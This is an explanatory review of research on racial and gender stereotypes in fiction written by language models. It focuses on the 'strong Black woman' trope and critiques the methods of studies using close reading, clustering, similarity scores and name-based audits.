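Bonil and colleagues found three themes in the stories about Black women, ancestry, inspiration and resilience, which together form a plot. The heroine inherits her character from ancestors who bravely faced racism, and she is proud of her origins. She experiences racism herself, keeps her dignity and fights back. By the end she is a role model for other Black people, in her family or beyond it.

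Ana, the heroine of a Sabiá-2 story that illustrates ancestry, is known for the strength and determination she inherited from forebears who had faced slavery "with indomitable courage". In a GPT-4o story that illustrates inspiration, Amina leaves her village at eighteen and becomes a tailor in Lagos. She wants to make something of herself and to show her younger cousins and the village girls that the world has room for their ambitions.

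The example of resilience, also written by Sabiá-2, is more violent. A woman named Ana is walking home from work when a group of white people surround her, insult her and throw stones. She isn't intimidated and answers with "words of power and resistance". The excerpt doesn't mention whether she is hurt or afraid, or whether anyone comes to help.

This Ana is the clearest case of endurance without help. Other heroines are less stoic. One Amina feels a lump in her throat and has known "moments of crushing exhaustion". In another GPT-4o story, an older woman called Mama Amina hands the heroine a pouch of cinnamon and tells her she looks stronger today. Bonil and colleagues also note that the characters build networks of support. The stories match the stereotype closely on inherited strength, racism and the duty to inspire, but less closely on emotional restraint and independence. Emotional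 restraint was rare in the persona studies too.

### The white heroine

The stories about white women have two linked themes, which the researchers call "self-discovery and new beginnings" and "belonging". The typical heroine is a worn-out professional in a busy city who lacks a sense of purpose. She travels to a historic town, discovers that she is an artist, or moves closer to nature.

In a story by the smaller LLaMA 3 model, Emily decides she no longer wants to work in an office. She studies fine arts, sells her paintings in a local gallery and starts to feel "like a complete person". GPT-4o's Eliza starts over in a small town by the sea, where she looks at something she has made, finds it imperfect but beautiful, and feels she is where she is meant to be. In another GPT-4o story, Emma finds a home in nature and feels that she belongs "not just to this place, but to herself".

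These women's problems are boredom and exhaustion, and they can solve them by leaving, without having to defeat anyone or set an example. A Black heroine in the other stories can't leave her problem behind in the same way, because it comes from how other people treat her.

Bonil and colleagues also describe the white heroines as more complex and their stories as more varied. The excerpts give less support to this. Quitting a city job to paint by the sea is as formulaic as defying racists, though more comfortable. The white heroines' names are also similar. Four of the five given in the paper are Emily, Emma, Eliza and Eleanor. The fifth is Clara, in a story by Sabiá-2, who reflects that all people carry their own history and beauty whatever the colour of their skin. This is an odd thought in a story about a woman's gratitude for life, and it may have come from the word "white" in the prompt.

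The white heroine's plot may simply be the one models usually write. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) examined 11,800 stories from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, with 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The prompts gave a nationality but no race or gender. In most of the American stories, a woman leaves a stressful life in the city, returns to her small hometown and organises an event that revives the community. She then stays as an artist, writer or community organiser. Apart from the event, this plot closely resembles the white women's stories in the Brazilian study.

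In the same collection, heroes all over the world save their communities by reviving old traditions. In a story for Ghana, the protagonist teaches the villagers dances that the young have forgotten, and the American heroine helps her town take pride in its heritage. A love of heritage is therefore common in GPT-4o-mini's fiction and doesn't by itself distinguish Black heroines. Bonil and colleagues found something more specific. Ana draws strength from her ancestors' survival of slavery, and she needs it against racists of her own day.

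### Two kinds of grandmother

Grandmothers also appear in stories about white heroines, so the treatment of family history can be compared more closely than the plots. Bonil and colleagues compared two GPT-4o stories from October 2024.

In the first story, a white woman called Eleanor leaves a library in the snow with a letter about a love her grandmother had kept hidden, and she quietly promises to remember it. In the second, a Black woman called Amara gathers her courage around her shoulders like a quilt and feels her grandmother, who used to tell her that "our roots go deep", beside her at every step. When Amara finally speaks, she speaks for the generations before her and those to come.

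Eleanor's grandmother is a private person with a secret, and Eleanor only has to remember her grandmother's past. Amara's grandmother has become a source of power and represents a whole people. Other Black heroines have similar relatives. Reyna finds her way by the stars and by her grandmother Mama Imani's stories of resilience. One heroine named Amina finds living up to her grandmother's hopes harder than facing prejudice or doubt.

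The last of these is the most interesting as fiction. The woman finds her family's hopes harder to bear than prejudice, and a good writer could use that inner conflict to question the duty to be strong. The excerpt is too short to tell whether GPT-4o did so, and the paper treats it as another example of resilience passed down from a grandmother.

From such examples, Bonil and colleagues conclude that white women in the stories can break with their past and start over, but Black women rarely can. The Amina who moves to Lagos seems to be only a partial exception. She leaves her village at eighteen for a future she couldn't have had there, but her ambition is partly for the sake of the girls she left behind, and the story opens with her back on her grandmother's porch after more than ten years away. As far as the excerpt shows, Eliza doesn't have to set an example for anyone or go back to the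 city.

The return to the village may have another source, because the heroines of GPT-4o-mini's American and Norwegian stories often come home from the big city too. Researchers would have to count how often white heroines return home and how often Black heroines leave for good to separate the two explanations.

### From Salvador to the African coast

The language of the prompt affected the stories, mainly those from OpenAI's models. When Bonil and colleagues asked in English for a story about a Black woman, GPT-4o often set it in Africa, usually on the coast or in Nigeria, and gave her an African name. Its Portuguese stories seldom tied her so openly to a place or culture.

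Sabiá wrote more about Brazilian life in both languages. In one of its stories, Yara practises capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, in the city of Salvador, and her legacy inspires future generations. LLaMA sometimes answered Portuguese prompts in English. The team discarded stories from Portuguese prompts that contained English sentences, and noticed that LLaMA's plots stayed the same in either language. Both LLaMA and Sabiá repeated subjects and plots more obviously than the GPT models.

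The English prompt did not mention Africa. A user in Chicago or London who asked GPT-4o for a story about a Black woman could still receive one about a Nigerian fishing village. The model may have treated "Black" as meaning "African", which would be a different stereotype from the strong Black woman of American tradition.

The African settings also make the contrast with white women harder to interpret. A tailor from a Nigerian village and a tired office worker in a big city differ in nationality and income as well as race. The village setting may account for some of the mentions of ancestors in the English stories, since GPT-4o-mini's villages were full of elders and half-forgotten customs wherever they were. It can't account for them in Sabiá's story about Ana, whose ancestors had faced slavery and who meets her attackers on the way home from work. The Portuguese stories are therefore better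 evidence that models linked strength to race itself, even though they come from outside the country where the stereotype developed.

### Problems with the evidence

Bonil and colleagues write that ancestry appears in "almost all" the stories about Black women and that "most" centre on strength and resistance, but they give no counts. They also don't report how many of the 82 stories were about Black women. If half were, there were on average only three for each combination of model version and language, which is too few to establish how GPT-4o's Portuguese stories differ from its English ones.

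The excerpts may also come from fewer stories than they seem to. The stone-throwing scene appears twice, as the reference passage for resilience and as an example of it. Eliza's new beginning by the sea illustrates both self-discovery and belonging. Every passage about an Ana comes from Sabiá-2 in May 2024, and it's unclear from the paper whether she is one heroine or several with the same name. One example of inspiration is the title of a chat, "Black Woman Inspires Hope", rather than a passage from a story. In August 2025 the researchers planned to release the stories once a journal or conference accepted the paper. Others can't check how typical the excerpts are until they have the full set.

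Some of the interpretations are debatable. In the stone-throwing scene, the attackers act "believing that their racial superiority gave them the right" to be violent. Bonil and colleagues object that this wording supports the false idea of racial superiority, and would have preferred a qualifier such as "supposedly". The phrase "their racial superiority" does take that superiority for granted. But the sentence reports what the attackers believe, after calling them arrogant and prejudiced, and many readers would see it as condemning racists. Both readings are reasonable, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

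One analyst first interpreted every story, knowing which heroines were Black and what the study was about. Discussion with colleagues can eliminate eccentric readings, but colleagues who have already heard an interpretation are likely to see it too. This makes discussion a weaker check than having two people classify the stories separately and measuring how often they agree.

The chat pages also hid settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. A model repeats itself more at a low temperature, and this alone may be why LLaMA and Sabiá seemed more repetitive than GPT-4o. The settings are less likely to explain the contrast between Black and white heroines, unless they changed between the two prompts.

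Bonil and colleagues anticipated many of these criticisms. They argue that the standards of a laboratory experiment don't suit the study of meaning, which depends on context and on who is reading. They quote the methodologist Joseph Maxwell, who holds that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from data and is not "an inherent property of a method". They also cite the linguist Jack Grieve's argument that a failure to replicate a study of language may reflect real variation in society and needn't mean the study was bad. They consider it normal in interpretive research for analysts to read the same story differently. They judge a reading by whether it is plausible, coherent and open about its assumptions. They add that only a human reader can see some things, such as the way a text says what it says.

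The two grandmothers are good evidence for that last point. A word count would score "grandmother" the same whether she left a love letter or the courage of a whole people, so a reader had to notice the difference. Delilah's story, which Marked Words did not flag, is further evidence.

The defence works less well for claims about frequency. Bonil and colleagues accept that both kinds of story may be valid and may match the lives of real women. They object to how regularly models tell one kind about Black women and the other about white women. But regularity has to be counted, and "almost all" is already a rough count. A careful reader could have tallied 82 short stories without giving up any of the interpretation, and the group's 2,100 stories are better suited to counting. The researchers also conclude that language models "amplify" racial and gender bias, but they did not make the comparison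 with stories by human writers that this claim would require.

They are more cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they limit their results to their own collection and warn that later models may behave differently. The contrast is credible within those limits because the excerpts on each side come from three developers' models and are consistent with the persona studies, in which other models also associated Black women with ancestors and resilience.

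The evidence on newer chatbots is only indirect. Between September 2025 and February 2026, McKenna and Tshuma had the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot complete 96 stories about characters with South African names. In *Insidious by Design* (2026), they reported that Black characters faced hardship, while white characters had plans and acted on them.

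## How often does the pattern appear?

No known study has measured how often the strong Black woman stereotype appears in fiction written by language models. Such a study would need to define the stereotype, state the prompt, and report the share of generated stories that show it. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) comes closest, using very short texts collected from GPT-3.5 in July 2023. About 42% of the texts about Black Americans were mainly about hardship, compared with about 4% of those about white Americans. But these figures combine men and women, and hardship is only one part of the stereotype.

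### What a prevalence figure needs

Researchers first need to define which traits count and how many a story must have to fit the stereotype. They also need to keep the prompt fixed, because the rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. "Write a story about a Black woman" and "Write a story about a Black woman who repairs clocks" may well produce different rates.

Researchers also need a comparison group. *Whose Story Gets Told?* had models summarise real people's life stories and found that resilience, family and personal growth were the most common themes even when the prompt left out the person's race and gender. Someone who read only the summaries about Black women could mistake this general tendency for a stereotype. If 90% of a model's Black heroines and 85% of its white heroines were resilient, the finding would be the five-point gap.

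At least two people should classify the stories separately, and the researchers should report how often they agree. When a pattern is common, though, agreement comes cheaply. Suppose two readers each find the pattern in 90% of the stories. Even if they were guessing, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

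If the two readers agreed on 90% of the stories and would have agreed on 82% by chance, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so their 90% would be less than halfway from chance to perfect.

Finally, the sample has to include enough stories. Suppose that 18 of 20 stories show the pattern. The rate is 90%, but its 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from roughly 70% to 97%. With 180 stories out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%. A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance, not the error caused by a vague definition or a leading prompt.

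### 2,100 stories in Portuguese

*Clustering Discourses* has the largest collection of stories made for this question. To follow up their close reading of 82 stories, Bonil and colleagues asked LLaMA 3.2-3B for 1,050 stories about Black women and 1,050 about white women.

Half of the prompts asked for a short story about a Black or a white woman. The other half added a name, because the researchers had noticed that the names models chose influenced the plot. They took the most popular names from 105 countries and used each one five times for a Black heroine and five times for a white one, so the names can't explain a difference between the two groups. The names also make the collection less Brazilian than its language suggests. The paper doesn't compare stories from prompts with and without a name.

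Comparing 2,100 stories by eye would be difficult, so the researchers used a program called BGE M3 to convert each one into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. The program gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, in Portuguese as well as in English. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, so two stories about a painter who moves to the coast should lie close together, and a story about a warrior queen should lie further away.

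An algorithm called DBSCAN then found clusters of stories in dense regions of the map. It starts a cluster from a story with enough close neighbours, adds those neighbours, and repeats this for each added story that also has enough close neighbours. It leaves out stories in sparse regions as outliers. Bonil and colleagues chose the algorithm and its settings using a score that rewards compact, well-separated clusters, and they got three clusters.

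To learn what the clusters had in common, three analysts read six stories from each. They took the three stories that were on average nearest to the rest of their cluster and the three that were furthest away. The published version of the paper gives the racial make-up of each group, as Bonil and colleagues charted it:

| Group | Typical story | About Black women | About white women |
|---|---|---|---|
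| Social overcoming | A heroine defeats racism, poverty or sexism and helps her community | 98% | 2% |
| Ancestral mythification | A queen, healer or priestess saves her people with magical powers | 100% | 0% |
| Subjective self-realization | A restless woman finds her purpose, often through art | 2% | 98% |
| Outliers | No common type | 53% | 47% |

In one story about overcoming social obstacles, Aisha becomes a beloved figure in her community and proves that one person can make a difference in the hardest conditions. Other heroines in this cluster work their way up to become doctors, teachers or community leaders. The few white women in the cluster also tend to overcome social obstacles.

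The example of ancestral mythification, which LLaMA wrote in Portuguese, is about a Black Queen who is secretly a sorceress. When a neighbouring king sends soldiers to conquer her city, she drives them off with storms and fires. Sophia, the heroine of the self-realization stories, has a stable career and a peaceful life but feels restless, and she ends up sharing her art with the world.

The social overcoming cluster resembles the stereotype most closely. The Black Queen is strong and protects her people, and women in her cluster often inherit their knowledge from older women. But she is a ruler with magic powers, and in the excerpt her enemy wants her city and doesn't mention her race. Whether she counts as a strong Black woman depends on the definition, so adding the first two clusters would not show how often the stereotype appears.

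### Why 98% is not the rate

The 98% in the table is the share of stories in the overcoming-hardship cluster that were about Black women, not the share of stories about Black women that were about overcoming hardship. Calculating how common the pattern was would require knowing how many stories the cluster contained, and the paper doesn't give the size of any group.

The missing sizes make an enormous difference. Both columns of invented numbers below add up to 2,100 stories, half of them about Black women, and both fit the published percentages:

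| | Few outliers | Many outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Social overcoming | 600 | 50 |
| Ancestral mythification | 389 | 43 |
| Subjective self-realization | 1,011 | 207 |
| Outliers | 100 | 1,800 |
| **Share of Black women's stories in the first two clusters** | **93%** | **9%** |

Nearly every Black heroine would be overcoming hardship or working magic if few of the stories were outliers, but if many were, most of these heroines would be in stories of no recognisable type. Nobody read any of the outliers.

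The outliers also complicate the claim that white women had the wider range of stories. The collection has equal numbers of Black and white heroines, but 53% of the outliers are about Black women. Stories about white women were therefore somewhat more likely to fall into a cluster, and nearly all of those that did went into the same one, while stories about Black women had two main clusters. Other clustering settings might have split the white heroines' cluster in two, so their stories weren't necessarily more repetitive. Still, the results suggest that Bonil and colleagues' strongest finding is the difference in subject rather than variety.

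The researchers trained classifiers to tell from a story's vector whether its heroine was Black or white. These averaged about 95% accuracy, and some versions made no mistakes. However, the stories about Black women often contained the words "Black woman" and "skin", and the paper doesn't mention removing such words before the test. A classifier could have relied partly on those words and done well even if the plots had been identical. The same words may also have caused the separation between the clusters.

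The analysts discussed their readings until they all agreed on them, but did not publish an agreement score. They read 18 stories, less than 1% of the collection, so it is unclear how many of the other stories in each cluster match the cluster's description.

Word clouds, which print frequent words in larger type, cover the whole collection. The clouds for Black women include "community", "strength", "justice", "fighting" and "never gave up", and those for white women include "felt", "soul", "purpose" and "creativity". "Courageous" and "determined" appear among the adjectives for both groups, which is another reason to compare them.

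The adjectives also hint at emotional restraint, the part of the stereotype that other studies seldom found. White women were described as "anxious", "uncomfortable", "sad" and "hesitant". The adjectives listed for Black women include "strong", "wise" and "mysterious", but none that suggest fear or sadness. The researchers selected these words from word clouds and didn't publish counts, so the difference still needs to be tested.

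*Clustering Discourses* is good evidence that LLaMA 3.2-3B wrote different kinds of stories about Black and white women. If two people classified a random sample of 200 of its stories about each group, they could also estimate how often the pattern appears in each, to within about seven percentage points.

The result would still apply only to short stories. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Llama 3.2-3B mentioned perseverance less often when the prompt identified a real person as a Black woman. The same small model may give fictional Black women lives of struggle while playing down the persistence of real Black women.

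### Counting hardship

Lee and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 13 kinds of text, including biographies, social media profiles, and tragic, funny and romantic stories. Each was about an African, Asian, Hispanic or white American man or woman. They collected 500 texts for each combination of text type, race or ethnicity, and gender, or 52,000 in all. They requested 30 words per text, and the average was about 27.

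A topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur together, divided the vocabulary into 15 topics. The two most common topics had "adversity" and "barrier" among their typical words, and the researchers interpreted them as hardship. They then calculated how many texts about each group had one of these as its main topic:

| Group, men and women together | Texts mainly about hardship |
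|---|---|
| African Americans | 41.86% |
| Asian Americans | 26.15% |
| Hispanic Americans | 18.65% |
| White Americans | 3.57% |

This study meets more of the requirements than any other. It uses fixed prompts and a comparison group, and with 13,000 texts per group, the margin of error is less than one percentage point. Its weakness is the definition, because a single phrase about breaking barriers can make hardship the main topic of a 27-word text. The count also doesn't show whether the character drew on her ancestors, refused help or inspired anyone, and the researchers didn't report results for women separately.

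The label "White American" apparently led GPT-3.5 to write about race too, but with the white man cast as someone who had advantages to make up for. The paper prints 20 randomly chosen stories about white American men, and most of them concern privilege, prejudice or diversity. In one, a man watches the sunset from his porch while reflecting on "a lifetime of privilege and unearned advantages".

### How alike the stories are

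Lee and colleagues were mainly interested in homogeneity, or how similar a model's texts about one group are to each other, compared with its texts about another group. People often see members of less powerful groups as more alike than members of dominant groups, and the researchers wanted to know whether ChatGPT's writing had the same bias.

They converted each text into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair with the same prompt:

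similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and those at right angles score 0. Five hundred texts make 124,750 pairs, and the full study has nearly 13 million scores. The researchers rescaled these scores in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically fall from their average.

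Texts about African Americans scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on similarity to one another than texts about white Americans. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women scored only 0.037 higher than texts about men. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans roughly 60% of the time. The figure for women compared with men would be about 51%, and it would be 50% if there were no difference.

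Similarity scores averaged 0.13 for texts about Black women, 0.12 for Black men, and −0.21 for both white women and white men. The sameness of GPT-3.5's texts about Black women was therefore almost entirely a matter of race. The small gap between Black women and Black men was statistically significant, but with millions of pairs nearly any gap would be. The test also assumes that the scores are independent, which they aren't, because each text belongs to 499 pairs. For both reasons, the sizes of the gaps are more informative than their significance.

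The racial gap appeared in all six alternative versions of the measurement. It also remained when Lee and colleagues removed every word for race and gender before making the vectors, a check that *Clustering Discourses* doesn't report.

### Sameness without strength

The similarity score measures how alike a model's stories are, which is different from how often they use the stereotype. If all the Black heroines were shy astronomers, the score would be high even though they had none of the four traits. The score might be lower for a set of stereotyped stories in which warriors, judges, nurses and queens all triumph over racism, because the settings vary.

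Lee and colleagues tested this distinction by instructing ChatGPT not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity. The share of texts about the three minority groups that contained "adversity" or "barrier" fell from about 25% to 3%. The texts about African Americans remained more alike than those about white Americans, but the gap shrank from 0.33 to 0.15. The gap for Hispanic Americans grew to 0.30. In another test, ChatGPT wrote about a chef making a special meal for a loved one. None of the texts about minority chefs contained "adversity" or "barrier", but they were still more alike than those about white chefs.

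Hardship thus explains at most part of the sameness. The texts about white characters did not cover a wider range of topics either, since each group's five most common topics accounted for 70% of the texts about white Americans and 68% of those about African Americans. The remaining difference may come from phrasing or sentence structure, which affect the vectors but not the topics.

Later models show a different balance between race and gender. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, used 200 prompts to collect 30-word stories about Black and white men and women from six models. One prompt asked for a character with a moral dilemma, a profession and a final decision. The study mainly tested whether models choose words more predictably for some groups, and found little sign that they do.

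In all three OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1), stories about Black women were the most alike, followed by those about white women, Black men and white men. Gender therefore mattered more than race in these models, the reverse of the result for GPT-3.5. In five of the six models, the gap between women and men was smaller for Black characters than for white ones. The stories about Black women were repetitive, but no more so than one would expect from adding the separate effects of race and gender.

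The results also differed by model. Chocolatine-Fusion-14B, a smaller open model, wrote more varied stories about Black people than about white people, and a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote more varied stories about women than about men.

### Stories written from pictures

Some models can write a story about a person in a photograph, so researchers can vary a character's appearance without mentioning race. Lee and Jeon (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, used computer-generated portraits of 20 fictional Black people, half of them women. Each person had two portraits, one with features that people see as more typically Black. These features include darker skin, hair texture, and the shape of the nose and lips.

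GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2-11B each wrote 50 stories of about 50 words for every portrait. Stories about the women were more alike than stories about the men, by 0.63 standard deviations for GPT-4o mini and 0.40 for Llama. The paper reports 0.15 for GPT-4 Turbo, but the whole column of results is identical to one from another analysis, probably because of a copying error. A fuller analysis in the same paper implies about 0.23.

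More typically Black features had a smaller effect, raising similarity by 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations overall. In GPT-4o mini and Llama, this came almost entirely from the women's portraits, where the increase was about 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. In GPT-4 Turbo, the increase was about the same for both sexes. Lee and Jeon mention that a related experiment with photographs of real people found no significant effect of this kind, so the effect may depend on the images.

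The study included no white faces, so it can't show whether Black women's stories were more alike than white women's. Lee and Jeon also acknowledge that their measure can't determine whether stereotyped topics became more common. For example, in the most similar pair they print, with a raw score of 0.97, a woman called Maya starts a community garden in a bustling city and brings her neighbours together, but the printed lines don't mention racism or ancestors. In another story, Maya dreams of painting the world in vibrant colours, much like LLaMA's white heroines.

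*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared the content of what models wrote about Black and white people in ten matching scenes. The words "troubled", "low-income" and "overcome" were typical of the texts about Black people, which tended to give them difficult childhoods. Given a picture of a Black man running, one model, LLaVA, placed him in a poor neighbourhood with few opportunities. These texts resemble the stereotype's plot in a way that a similarity score can't detect, but the comparison did not separate women from men.

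### What researchers have tested, and when

The table lists the main studies of generated stories and similar short texts that are relevant to Black characters. One of them, *Language models generate widespread intersectional biases*, used prompts that did not specify race, and the models often left out minority characters or gave them subordinate roles.

| Study | Models | Date | Prompt | What it measured |
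|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Not named for the stories | Published May 2023 | English; story about a Black woman; 30 stories per group | Distinctive words |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | July 2023 | English; 13 kinds of 30-word text | Similarity and main topic |
| *Language models generate widespread intersectional biases* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2, PaLM 2 | Models of 2022–2023 | Open-ended; race not stated; 500,000 outputs | Omission and subordination |
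| Bonil and colleagues, 82 stories | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Sabiá, LLaMA 3 | May–December 2024 | Portuguese and English; short story | Themes, by close reading |
| Lee and Jeon, pictures | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.2-11B | By March 2025 | English; 50-word story about a portrait | Similarity |
| Lee and Jeon, written prompts | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Chocolatine, Phi-4 | By May 2025 | English; 30-word stories from 200 prompts | Similarity |
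| Bonil and colleagues, 2,100 stories | LLaMA 3.2-3B | Published September 2025 | Portuguese; short story, half with a given name | Clusters, with 18 stories read closely |
| McKenna and Tshuma | Free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot | September 2025–February 2026 | 96 stories to complete; South African names | Patterns by race and gender |

GPT-4.1, from spring 2025, is the newest model in the table with a direct comparison between Black and white women, and that comparison measures only how similar the stories were. The evidence on what happens in the stories covers only models from 2024 or earlier. It comes from two languages, and the most detailed work comes from a single Brazilian group.

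McKenna and Tshuma's stories are more recent, but they don't establish how common the pattern is. The main contrast they found between the sexes was that female characters had rich inner lives and little outward ambition, while men's stories ended with the men moving forward. If that also holds for the Black women among them, these heroines had more of the introspection that LLaMA gave to white women rather than Black women. With only 96 stories divided among four chatbots, both races and both sexes, any rate would be very uncertain.

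Other recent work on generated fiction addresses different questions. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), for instance, compares children's stories in eight languages to separate the influence of language from that of cultural setting. In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 empirical papers published up to December 2025 and found that research on the subject concentrated heavily on detecting bias by technical means, so the gap isn't due to a general neglect of bias. They criticise this research for reducing Blackness to measurable variables, and the same objection could apply to a count of resilient heroines made without reading the stories.

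No known study has compared stories about Black and white women from models released in 2026, so the rate in current models is unknown. Older results can't be used to estimate it, because even among models from the same period, some wrote more varied stories about Black people and others wrote less varied ones. A new model could differ from its predecessors in either direction.

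## Does the pattern depend on naming race, and is it specific to Black women?

How a prompt identifies a character makes a large difference. When prompts did not specify race, the models of 2023 rarely wrote about recognisably Black women, and they often cast Black characters as the person who needs help. Names and pictures can lead models to write a story of hardship even when the prompt has no racial label. Models also write parts of that story about Black men, Haitians and queer people, so it is not specific to Black women. The theme of strength inherited from ancestors may be more specific to them, but no known study has made the comparison needed to confirm this.

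### When the prompt leaves race open

The 500,000-output audit listed in the table above is the largest test of such prompts, and it has appeared under more than one title. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 100,000 texts each from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023.

Each prompt asked for a story of up to 100 words about Americans in an everyday situation. The 50 situations covered 15 school subjects, 15 jobs, and 20 scenes between friends, siblings or romantic partners. Each situation had a neutral version and a version in which one character has more power than the other. In the neutral school stories, a student excels in a subject, while in the others a star student helps a struggling one. The researchers ran each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times per model.

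They inferred race from first names, since about 91% of the responses gave no surname. For most groups they used the voter records of Florida, in which some 27 million people had stated their race:

probability of a race, given a name = voters with that name and race / all voters with that name

About 73% of Florida voters named Jamal are Black, so each Jamal in a story counts as 0.73 of a Black character. This method can estimate averages but can't identify a particular character's race. It also assumes that a model's characters with a given name have the same racial mix as Florida voters with that name.

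By this measure, between 71% and 84% of the characters in the neutral stories were white, depending on the model and setting, compared with about 59% of the US population. No other group exceeded 13%. The typical minority group's share of characters was between 22% and 66% of its share of the population.

The table shows how often five names occurred in the school stories. Each name is the most common one in the audit that strongly suggests its group. Each column covers 75,000 stories.

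| Name | Group it suggests | Student who excels | Star student who helps | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White women | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White men | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Latina women | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Jamal | Black men | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | Black women | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Shieh and colleagues summarised such counts with a subordination ratio:

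subordination ratio = share of a group among characters who need help / share of the group among characters who give it

Jamal's ratio in school stories is 211 / 40, or about 5.3. A ratio below 1 means a group more often gives help. Shieh and colleagues reported in a later summary of the audit that Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once.

The researchers calculated a typical ratio for each combination of model, setting, race and gender. Asian, Black, Latine and Middle Eastern characters were more often the ones who needed help in 104 of 120 combinations, while the same was true of white characters in only 1 of 30.

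Amari is a striking exception, but only as the star student and only in stories by PaLM 2. The name occurs once in the workplace stories, for someone who needs help, and never in the stories about friends, siblings and partners. The audit's clearest result about Black women with recognisably Black names is therefore that very few appear. Even Amari's role as the star student is weak evidence of the strong Black woman stereotype, because the prompt specified that the star student would help someone.

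### The rescued father and the strong heroine

In one of Claude 2.0's workplace stories, Jamal is a father of three who has lost his job and can't feed his family. A social worker called Sara arranges groceries, free summer meals for the children and a payment plan with the power company. Jamal thanks her, and she replies that helping people is her calling. The story mentions nothing he did to help himself. Shieh and colleagues call this the white saviour stereotype, in which a minority character's troubles mainly serve to show how good the white character is.

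Jamal is almost the reverse of Delilah Washington, the executive assistant who proved her colleagues wrong and won a promotion. Both characters start with serious problems, but Sara solves Jamal's, while Delilah solves her own with talent and determination and without help, as the stereotype expects of a strong Black woman.

The same models can write both kinds of story. The audit tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that Cheng and colleagues found to associate Black women with strength. The results probably differ because the two experiments left different choices to the model. A request for a story about a Black woman already makes her the main character, so the model chooses only what happens to her. When the request is for a story about a star student and a struggling one, what happens is already set, and the model chooses who gets which part.

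The subordination ratio measures how often a model casts someone in a part, not how it portrays her in that part. Suppose a model writes 10,000 stories about a star student and a struggling one, and makes the star a Black girl in 20 and the struggling student a Black girl in 200. The subordination ratio for Black girls is then 10. If a user now asks for 100 stories about a Black girl who is a star student, she will be the star in all 100, but every story might still praise her inherited strength.

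Even so, the two results can't be combined to estimate what users see, because neither study measured how many people mention race in their prompts. The audit also didn't examine whether the few Black heroines who appeared unprompted had the stereotype's four traits.

### Names, dialects and pictures

Users can also suggest a character's race without stating it. Using surnames to do this reduced resilience language in Lutz and colleagues' persona experiments, partly because the models didn't always recognise the names as Black. The South African names that McKenna and Tshuma gave to four chatbots in 2025 and 2026 were easier to associate with a race.

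They used 12 names, including their own, and two opening lines. In one, the character gets out of bed. In the other, the character collects a school-leaving certificate and can't wait to tell the family. Each chatbot completed each line once per name.

Characters with Black African names usually lived in or near townships, the areas to which apartheid had confined Black South Africans. They were short of money, their families had made sacrifices for them, and they hoped for a better life. ChatGPT's Mthokozisi Sithole straightens his sheets the way his grandmother taught him and carries a notebook of business ideas and half-written poems. He whispers encouragement to himself in isiZulu before going out. Schalk, whose name suggests a white Afrikaner, instead has a timetable that runs from a family celebration that night to joining the engineering society in February.

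The Black women in the excerpts are no closer to the stereotype than Mthokozisi, a man with a wise grandmother, a hard life and quiet courage. Grok's Nompilo Tshuma, for example, has an "old weight" in her chest and a text message from a former lover, but no career or plans. Jean is the character who wants to serve the community, and in Grok's version hopes to run free financial workshops for township families. McKenna and Tshuma chose the name Jean because it signals neither race nor gender.

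The study can't establish much about Black women in particular. Only two of the 12 names were clearly Black women's names, and a third, Thando, is more often a man's name but is also common among women. Depending on whether Thando is counted, that leaves 16 to 24 stories across four chatbots. The names also suggest a language and nationality, so the township settings may reflect what the models have learned about South Africa rather than about Black people in general.

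Context can also override a name. The first story ChatGPT wrote about a character named Sioux McKenna featured a mysterious stranger and a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When the real McKenna tried again while logged in to her own account, the character was a South African researcher drinking rooibos tea and thinking about a seminar.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* barely tests whether dialect acts as another indirect cue to race. The interviews full of poverty and absent fathers came from a prompt that told the model to be "an African American" man or woman from a particular city and to tell a life story, so it named race as plainly as the persona studies did. Many of the interviews also stressed giving back to the community.

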